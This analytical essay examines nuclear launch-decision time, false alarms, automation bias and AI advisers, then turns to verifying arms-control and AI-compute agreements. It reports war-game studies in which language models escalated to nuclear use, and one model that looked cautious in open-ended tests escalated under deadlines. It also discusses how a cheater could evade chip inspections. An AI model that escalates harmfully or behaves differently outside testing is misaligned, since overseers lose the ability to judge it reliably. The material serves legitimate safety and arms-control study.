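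The deadline applies only to missiles in silos. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* points out that most deployed American weapons are on submarines, which can wait, so a president who lets minute 23 pass may lose the silo missiles but can still retaliate. Congress has asked for a study of ways to give presidents more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, says the request reflects a fear that the United States might launch on a false warning.

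### What officers did with the spare minutes

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Officers called a conference, missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch.

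On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Soviet ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing.

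The American officers used the minutes they had to check sensors that the fault did not affect. Petrov had no confirmation from other sensors when he made his report, so he judged the warning by whether the attack made sense.

Some rough numbers show why such judgements are harder in a crisis. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a real attack each year, and the warning system never misses an attack but produces one serious false alarm every ten years. An alarm on an ordinary day then has about a 1% chance of being real. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise this only to about 9%. But if leaders in a confrontation see a 5% chance of attack in the coming week, then on their estimate an alarm from the original system that week has about a 96% chance of being real.

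Those leaders could easily be wrong about the 5%. If the true figure were 0.1%, the alarm would have only about a 34% chance of being real. A second sensor with different weaknesses is most valuable in this situation, because its readings do not depend on anyone's guess about the enemy's intentions. Petrov's alarm came at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

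### How AI saves minutes and how it costs them

AI could speed up the checking. In 1979, the screens showed an attack that no sensor had detected. Software that compares satellite, radar and communications data as they arrive could have identified the mismatch within seconds. If such software cut the time for confirming an attack and reaching the president from 12 minutes to 6, the president would have 16 minutes to decide instead of 10. This would help only if leaders used the extra time to decide, rather than expecting a faster answer.

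Horowitz urges caution because too few real nuclear attacks have occurred to train such software on. Developers would have to use simulated attacks, which may leave out the unusual event that causes the next false alarm, as sunlight on clouds did in 1983. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals. And armed forces that trust the software completely may employ fewer watch officers, leaving nobody to question an alarm as Petrov did.

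Keeping the officer does not fully solve the problem, because people tend to accept a machine's answer without looking for mistakes, which is called automation bias. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew did not have enough time to find the error, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

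Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely. Horowitz argues that speed pushes people towards fast, intuitive judgement and away from slower, deliberate reasoning, a distinction drawn from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Pogrebna and Paul, in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, describe a workshop that used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with AI-assisted information, to study how human and machine biases interact.

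AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic gliders, which are launched by rocket and then manoeuvre towards the target, cut the time for a decision from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. It attributes part of their ability to evade sensors and defences to AI-enabled navigation and control.

That estimate probably overstates the loss for an attack on the United States. An infrared satellite would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, so the first warning would come as early as before. Ground radars would detect the glider much later than an ordinary warhead, because it flies lower. The president would therefore wait longer for independent confirmation, which officers relied on in 1979.

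AI can also shorten the time for nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. Horowitz developed this argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons. Armed forces want machines that act faster than an opponent can respond, but a government that expects to lose a war within hours may fear having no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It may then adopt launch on warning or authorize junior commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons.

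AI Frontiers reports that in the first four weeks of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces, which used AI to track and analyse targets, struck more than 10,000 of them, an average of one every four minutes. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but in a war with a nuclear power, some strikes at that rate could hit radars or communications that also serve the country's nuclear forces, and its leaders would have little time to work out whether that was deliberate.

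### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. States can face the same problem, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

His model of crisis stability, in which a successful surprise attack is worth *h* and peace is worth 1, can show what a shorter window does to this fear. Suppose a country that comes under attack has a chance *w* of noticing in time and launching its own forces. The result is then the same as if both sides had attacked at once, which the model values at 0. Surprise therefore succeeds less often, and its expected value drops from *h* to *h*(1 − *w*). Waiting is better than attacking as long as the perceived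 chance of an enemy attack is below

**1 − h(1 − w)**

Suppose *h* is 0.9. If each side has an 80% chance of responding in time, waiting is better until the perceived chance of attack reaches 82%. If faster weapons cut the chance of responding in time to 20%, that threshold falls to 28%.

Suppose both governments in a severe crisis see a 10% chance that the other wants war. That alone would not make either attack. But each must also consider that a rival that does not want war may have decided to strike first out of fear. If each puts the chance of that at 20%, the total chance of attack is 10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%, or 28%. With the short window, waiting is then no longer better than attacking. With the long window, both governments would still be far below the 82% at which attacking becomes the better choice.

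A government can raise *w* by deciding faster, but this increases the risk of launching on a false alarm. A government whose forces can survive an attack avoids this trade-off.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight imaginary countries. One language model played all eight countries in each simulation, and the researchers compared five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The simulations started in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

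All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and even when the scenario began peacefully. They tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that details of the instructions probably affected the results. Much newer models have replaced these five, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a later experiment at King's College London in which three models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first. The simulation sometimes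 replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was changed knew that this was an accident.

The actions formed a ladder from surrender at −95 to an all-out nuclear attack at 1,000, with business as usual at 0, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and a threat of all-out nuclear attack at 850. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

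Nine games had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, but half of these games ended well before the deadline.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
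| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. Deadlines barely changed the average actions of Claude and Gemini, but they made GPT-5.2 escalate much further. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of all-out attack). Several opponents had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and did not predict the change.

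Payne acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included a fight for the regime's survival and a feared first strike. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 also held back in early first-strike games without an enforced deadline. That comparison is fairer, but it rests on very few games.

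The deadlines also differed from those in a missile attack because they limited the number of turns, while the models could take as long as they needed on each one. A side losing near the end had no later chance to recover. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. The result is therefore more relevant to states that believe they are about to lose their last chance, as in a preventive war, than to leaders who have too few minutes to check a warning.

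The first-strike scenario, in which the models were told that an enemy attack might be imminent, illustrates reciprocal fear. Whether they attacked or held back at first depended on how much they trusted this warning. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn because it read its opponent's repeated warnings as cover for final preparations. In another, Claude noted significant gaps in the available intelligence and began without escalating. Gemini then backed down, and Claude later escalated gradually and won.

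At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The ladder included eight concessions, from a small gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them. All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

These figures are a poor forecast of how governments would behave, because the games rewarded territorial gains and put no lives at risk. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise estimates. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis scenario.

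The games are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have concluded that the model was cautious, perhaps too cautious. To discover its mistake, the government would have had to test the model when time was running out, which is when leaders would most want advice.

### How people decide

People have not done especially well in similar tests. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays an American president who learns of an incoming attack and has about 15 minutes to respond. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran their study between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

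Advisers in the simulation offer three ways to retaliate. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian article, quotes Kütt as saying that most participants picked one and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. The two researchers conclude that a president facing an incoming strike may not behave as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes.

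The participants were not presidents, and they knew that no missiles were coming. A high launch rate under a 15-minute deadline also does not show how many would have launched with an hour to decide.

Other experiments suggest that the list of options matters as much as time pressure. Weiner later asked survey participants to choose a nuclear response, and more of them declined to launch when "don't launch" was on the list. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* quotes her as saying that some people wanted this option but did not have the presence of mind to ask for it. She thinks advisers should have to present it as prominently as the others.

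*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, describes a study in which 2,957 Americans read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians, depending on the version. The expected American deaths from continuing the war ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number. Support for the strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save, and was significant even when that number was 100.

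The researchers then let everyone choose among the ground war and the two nuclear strikes. Some people who had rejected a nuclear strike now chose the one that would kill 100,000, because it looked mild compared with the one that would kill 2 million. Shops use the same effect when they put an overpriced item next to the one they want to sell.

Slovic and colleagues set no time limit, so haste cannot explain these choices. But a short window probably makes the problem worse, because a president with ten minutes has little chance to question the list or ask for something that is not on it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy had nearly two weeks, and Payne notes that the recorded discussions among his advisers ran to 43 hours. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first frantic days, and the advisers later dropped them.

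These findings also apply to AI advisers. If software drafts the president's options, what it includes and in what order could sway the decision even if the president never sees a recommendation.

### Whether a government would delegate a launch

AI Frontiers argues that experiments like Payne's address the wrong danger, because no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. An American law for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Laws can change, but AI Frontiers argues that the political motives for keeping human control will last, because leaders do not give away the most important decision they could make.

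It expects authoritarian rulers to be even less willing. China reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for AI to make nuclear decisions. Armed forces mostly want AI to find moving targets, whereas nuclear plans rely largely on fixed targets chosen long in advance.

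Horowitz also sees reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want equipment that works and test it before use, and leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. He points out that many predictions of disaster assume governments will ignore these reasons.

This is a good case against fully automatic launch in the United States and China, at least while both are confident that they could retaliate. It is weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war, as the Soviet Union did when it developed Perimeter. By most accounts, Perimeter left the final decision to people but controlled who could make it and when. If the system detected an attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders.

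AI can also shape a launch decision when no one has formally delegated that decision to it. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who come to depend on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with little thought, which in effect leaves the adviser in charge. AI Frontiers considers this unlikely, because leaders trust their own judgement and few Americans trust what AI tells them. But a president who learns of an attack at minute 12 cannot independently check the warning. By then, software may have identified the missiles, estimated their targets and ranked the responses, and trusting their own judgement would not help the president spot a false radar track.

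The wording of the promises therefore matters. Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 American nuclear policy went further and promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which should cover the warning as well as the launch. Even that would not have saved the British Tornado, since the Patriot crew was in the loop too. A stronger rule would require an independent sensor to confirm any attack before officers present it to the president as real, even if waiting meant losing the missiles in the silos.

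## Timely detection and how inspectors could achieve it for AI

Arms inspectors, like warning officers, need independent evidence, but they usually have weeks or months to collect it, depending on how quickly a cheater could complete a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has built an inspection timetable on this principle. The timetable is the most fully worked-out version of timely detection, which means finding a violation early enough for a response to matter.

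### From bomb material to an inspection timetable

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to make bombs. It begins with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

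The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary assumes that the country has already built its workshops, tested its methods, and made all the non-nuclear parts. The agency uses conversion times to help set its timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The table shows the goals the IAEA listed in 2001 for countries where it had not ruled out undeclared nuclear material.

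| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

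Inspectors can check low-enriched uranium less often because a cheater would still have to enrich it further. But for metal, the detection goal is longer than the time needed to turn it into weapon parts. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts almost three weeks before the next inspection.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) considers the estimate of 7 to 10 days realistic. He estimates that American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks even a month is far too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would first have to report to the agency's board, which would then report to the UN Security Council. An agreement can therefore gain more time by keeping weapon-usable material out of a country than by sending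 inspectors more often.

Accounting errors limit what inspectors can find. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1% of the material processed. Cochran calculates that a country with a large plant could take a significant quantity in about a month and hide the loss within that error. The IAEA designs its sampling to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

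Inspectors have not always met the goals either. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) reports that in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### What Iran's one-year breakout time measured

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers wanted a breakout time of at least a year, meaning Iran would need that long to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that before an interim deal in 2013, Iran needed only two to three months. Iran then had a stock of uranium enriched to 20%, and reaching that level takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

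The agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and it let Iran enrich with only 5,060 simple centrifuges. Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plants. If they had noticed within days that Iran was rushing to build a bomb, other governments would have had most of a year to respond.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. By June 2020, estimates of the breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports American estimates of as little as one week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

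Detection became slower over the same period. In February 2021 Iran ended daily access and short-notice inspections. This raised the risk of a breakout between visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). If Iran needed a week to break out and inspectors came once a month, they could discover the breakout more than three weeks after it was complete.

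Critics of the one-year target often say that it measured material and not a usable weapon. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* points out that uranium in the form of gas or powder is of little use in a bomb. Iran would have had to turn it into metal, shape the core, build an explosive device around it and fit the result to a missile. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought this other work would take about a year and that Iran could do it while enriching the uranium, so its first weapon was about a year away in total.

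In April 2022, when Iran's breakout time was down to about a week, a State Department official estimated that the other work needed to build a weapon would still take about a year. By that estimate, Iran was hardly any closer to a weapon, even though it had cut its breakout time by a factor of about fifty.

The breakout time still matters because enrichment is the easiest part of building a weapon to monitor. Engineers can shape metal and test explosives in small workshops that inspectors may never find. Once Iran had moved weapons-grade uranium away from a known plant, other governments might have lost their last good chance to stop it, even if a working weapon was still a year away. The breakout time is therefore a cautious estimate of the response window, and the time to a working weapon is a generous one. The Arms Control Association warns that treating the breakout time as the whole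 window can be used to justify a military strike, which would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran to build a bomb.

The one-year target also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, though the American government thought it more likely to use secret ones. A breakout to a single untested bomb would also have made little military sense, and building several would have taken longer and given inspectors more chances to notice.

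Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Iran had declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not seen the plant by November 2026, and that the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the other enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to say how soon they would notice a new programme.

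### How much cheating a government can tolerate

Since the 1980s, American governments have asked whether a treaty allows "effective verification". The diplomat Paul Nitze defined this in 1988 as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. An inspection system can meet this standard without catching every violation.

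In *The New START Treaty*, Gottemoeller (2010) applied a similar test to the agreement she had just negotiated with Russia, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. She told senators that the United States could detect significant cheating well before it became a threat. Much of her case rested on American forces rather than inspections. Even large-scale cheating would leave American submarines and bombers able to retaliate, so Russia would gain little and the United States would have time to respond.

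*Senate Executive Report 111-6*, from a U.S. Senate committee, notes that a breakout could matter more as arsenals shrink. The committee wanted the president to certify every year that American monitoring would give timely warning of one. Some military projects by their nature give plenty of warning. The committee argued that if the United States tried to build a missile defence against Russia's whole arsenal, Russia could watch the planning and construction and would have ample time to react. Stopping Russia's missiles would have required at least 2,000 interceptors, and the United States had deployed only 30 in more than a decade.

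The same inspections could therefore be adequate for one country but not another, because a government sure of its nuclear forces can tolerate a hidden AI project that might alarm a government with no nuclear forces. Governments also have no agreed AI equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium. The nearest candidate is an amount of computing work, measured as the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, but better methods keep reducing how much a given model needs.

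Building a large data centre is slow and visible from space, but a finished one, like a store of plutonium metal, can be diverted quickly. Its owner can switch thousands of chips from serving customers to training a secret model within hours, so most of the warning time has to come from the weeks or months that the training takes.

### Why inspectors should sometimes be unpredictable

Game theorists study how an inspector and a possible cheater respond to each other. In *Compliance Quantified* (1996), Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty applied such models to arms control and nuclear safeguards. In the simplest version, a country gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *b* if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *p*. Cheating does not pay if

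**p > g ÷ (g + b)**

Inspectors need a detection probability of just over 20% if the loss is four times the gain, and more than 50% if the loss equals the gain.

Inspectors who expect a country to comply have little reason to spend money on checking, but once they stop checking, the country gains by cheating. Inspectors do better if they commit publicly to a level of inspection, because they want to prevent violations more than to catch violators. Treaties that fix the number of inspections in advance make this commitment easier to believe.

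The number can be public while the dates stay secret. Suppose inspectors visit a site about 12 times a year and always recognise a violation that is under way. If they come exactly every 30 days, a cheater who needs 7 days can start after one visit and finish before the next, so the chance of detection is zero. If they instead have a one-in-thirty chance of arriving on any given day, the chance that they come during those 7 days is

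**1 − (29/30)^7 ≈ 21%**

This would be barely enough to deter a cheater whose loss if caught is four times the gain. But random visits work less well than regular ones against slow violations. If the cheater needs 40 days, regular monthly visits are certain to catch the violation, while random ones have only a 74% chance. Inspectors who don't know how quickly a cheater could act should combine the two.

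### What inspections give away

The information that inspections reveal can also make the inspected state easier to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that an agreement is possible only if some level of transparency can assure states of each other's compliance without endangering the state being inspected. For many weapons no such level exists, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason that arms control is rare.

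Iraq had grounds for this fear in the 1990s, when American intelligence used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

AI makes the trade-off harsher. Inspectors might learn where the most important data centres are, which could help a rival sabotage them, or how a company trains its models, which could help a rival catch up. They might also learn what an army uses the models for. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look deeply into both. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on watermarks, separate hardware or other features that would distinguish military AI. These features might help control military systems, but they would not reveal a secret training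 run, which could look entirely civilian until it ended.

Arms controllers have sometimes eased the trade-off by measuring very little. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how inspectors used a radiation detector that could tell the two apart by their neutrons. They add that nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

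### Checking computing power step by step

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on checking chips, which avoids this problem. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. Under Plan A, a proposal for a long pause that Gan analyses, each side would declare its compute, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and train models only in audited clusters.

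In a **declaration**, each country lists its chips and where they are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Inspectors could compare the factories' production records with the chips that data centres report. New START similarly gave every missile and bomber its own identifier.

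**Site inspection.** Inspectors count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the declared list. They can also check the electricity supply, since a site that draws far more power than its declared chips need probably has undeclared ones. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has moved equipment between visits. However, counting chips does not show what they are being used for.

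In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs. Each chip would periodically store a short digital fingerprint of the model in its memory. The developer would record each training run's data and settings and save copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors could take fingerprints from a chip, ask the developer to show which training run they came from, and repeat small parts of that run to see whether the results matched. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret one.

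Logs help inspectors detect cheating in time because they cover the period between visits. Without them, a cheater could pause a secret run when inspectors arrived and resume it when they left. A fingerprint by itself reveals almost nothing about the model, which eases the transparency trade-off. Repeating part of a run reveals more, so inspectors would probably have to do it on secured computers at the developer's site.

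**Sampling.** Inspectors cannot examine every chip, so they choose some at random and check their logs.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Suppose a cheater misuses a fraction *f* of the declared chips. A chip chosen at random has a 1 − *f* chance of being innocent. If inspectors choose *n* chips independently, the chance that all of them are innocent is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one misused chip is therefore

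**1 − (1 − f)^n**

If a cheater misuses 1% of the chips and inspectors check 300, the chance of a hit is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of chips misused | Misused chips out of 1 million | Chance of a hit with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |

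The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips being misused, and hardly at all on the total. To find misuse of 1%, they need about 300 checks whether a country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. As a country's stock grows, a secret project of a given size becomes a smaller share of it, so inspectors need a larger sample to find it. If the stock doubles every year, the number of checks needed to find that project also doubles every year.

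The formula assumes that a check never misses misuse. If the cheater can falsify half of the logs, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of finding misuse. The formula also assumes that the owner cannot influence which racks the inspectors choose. An owner who knows which racks they will visit can keep the secret run elsewhere.

False alarms are a further problem. If faults make the logs of one in a thousand compliant chips look suspicious, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep this chance at the IAEA's 5%, the error rate would have to be below about one in 6,000. With a higher error rate, inspectors would need a second test before accusing anyone, which would lengthen the assessment.

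The same arithmetic applies to finding chips with secret modifications. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices from the factory. If a government had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If it had tampered with 100, the chance would be less than 10%. Sampling is therefore a much better defence against secretly training a large model, which takes thousands of such devices, than against stealing a finished one, which may take only one device.

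### How often inspectors need to come

If inspection dates are predictable, a cheater will start just after a visit, so the whole interval between visits adds to the detection delay. In the earlier example of a secret AI programme, everything after detection took seven months, so inspectors had five months to detect a 12-month breakout and one month to detect an 8-month one.

Suppose inspectors can check 1,200 chips a year and the cheater misuses 1% of all the chips. The table shows the chance that inspectors find a misused chip in time if the cheater starts the day after a visit.

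| Schedule | 12-month breakout | 8-month breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chips every three months | 95% | 0% |
| 100 chips every month | 99% | 63% |

Smaller, more frequent samples find a fast breakout sooner without more checks in total, but they require more travel and disrupt data centres more. Analysis also adds delay. If a laboratory needs two weeks to examine the logs, the results of the first monthly visit arrive two weeks too late to stop the 8-month breakout. If inspectors instead checked 50 chips every two weeks, the results of the first visit would arrive just in time, but with only a 40% chance of a hit.

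Devices that report continuously could remove the wait between inspectors' visits. Aarne and Petrie discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would let others verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. The processor could also block a forbidden use. Blocking might make a response unnecessary, but a hidden flaw in the processor would then do much more harm, because inspectors might rely on the device and visit less often.

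### Chips that nobody declared

These probabilities apply only to declared chips. If the secret run takes place in an undeclared building, inspectors cannot find it by checking declared sites, however many checks they make. Better inspection of declared sites also gives a cheater more reason to use hidden ones, as American officials expected Iran to do.

Undeclared chips can also make timely detection impossible by shortening the time a breakout takes. For example, training a dangerous model might take 100,000 chips three months, or 300,000 chip-months.

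| Hidden chips | Time to train the model | Time left for detection if everything afterwards takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 37,500 | 8 months | 1 month |
| 50,000 | 6 months | none |

A cheater with more than about 43,000 hidden chips finishes its project before a response can take effect, even if someone discovers the project on its first day. If the country has 5 million chips, inspectors must account for more than 99% of them to rule this out, which is about as accurate as the accounts at a plutonium plant.

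Governments are far from that accuracy today. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The uncertainty in that estimate alone is larger than the hidden stock the example allows. An agreement would need an amnesty or a careful search of old sales records before inspectors could rely much on its first declaration.

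A hidden data centre is easier to spot than a hidden enrichment plant. Cochran cites an estimate that centrifuges able to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 43,000 AI chips would need about 65 megawatts, more than 600 times as much. Intelligence agencies could look for power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat.

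Inspectors who look for secret AI data centres by their power use would still find many factories and ordinary data centres that use as much. A cheater could also split the chips among ten smaller sites, which would slow training somewhat, or hide them inside a steelworks. In such cases, tips from employees may be more useful than satellite pictures, since a large project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

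### What is ready today

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Registry of new chips | Feasible with existing sales and production records, but weak on older chips |
| Counting chips, seals, cameras and power checks | Usable now if governments grant access |
| Chips that prove their identity or location | Commercial versions exist, but not ones that rival governments would trust |
| Fingerprints and repeated training runs | Tested in research, not in a rival's large data centre |
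| Tamper-proof guarantee processors | Still in development |

Mauricio Baker compared AI with three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and to set up an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. They found that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

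Companies already sell some of the parts. Nvidia's data-centre chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and run approved software, and in 2025 it developed optional software that could help locate them. Aarne and Petrie doubt that such commercial products are strong enough for a treaty. Chipmakers design them to resist ordinary thieves and hackers, and they rush new chips to market with less security testing. A rival government would also suspect a back door. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

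One answer is to use two security processors, each made by a different side, and lock the chip whenever their outputs disagree, so that neither side could exploit its own back door alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. They consider the case around the chip the harder problem, because both sides would have to trust it and engineers have no reliable way to prove that a physical seal is secure.

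They think governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly and strengthen it over time. Chips already in use would remain a weakness, though their share of computing power would shrink. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip carried a guarantee processor, older chips would supply no more than an eighth of the total after three years. That could still be enough for a secret project, so inspectors would have to keep counting the old chips until they wore out.

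## How long an agreement to pause AI development can hold

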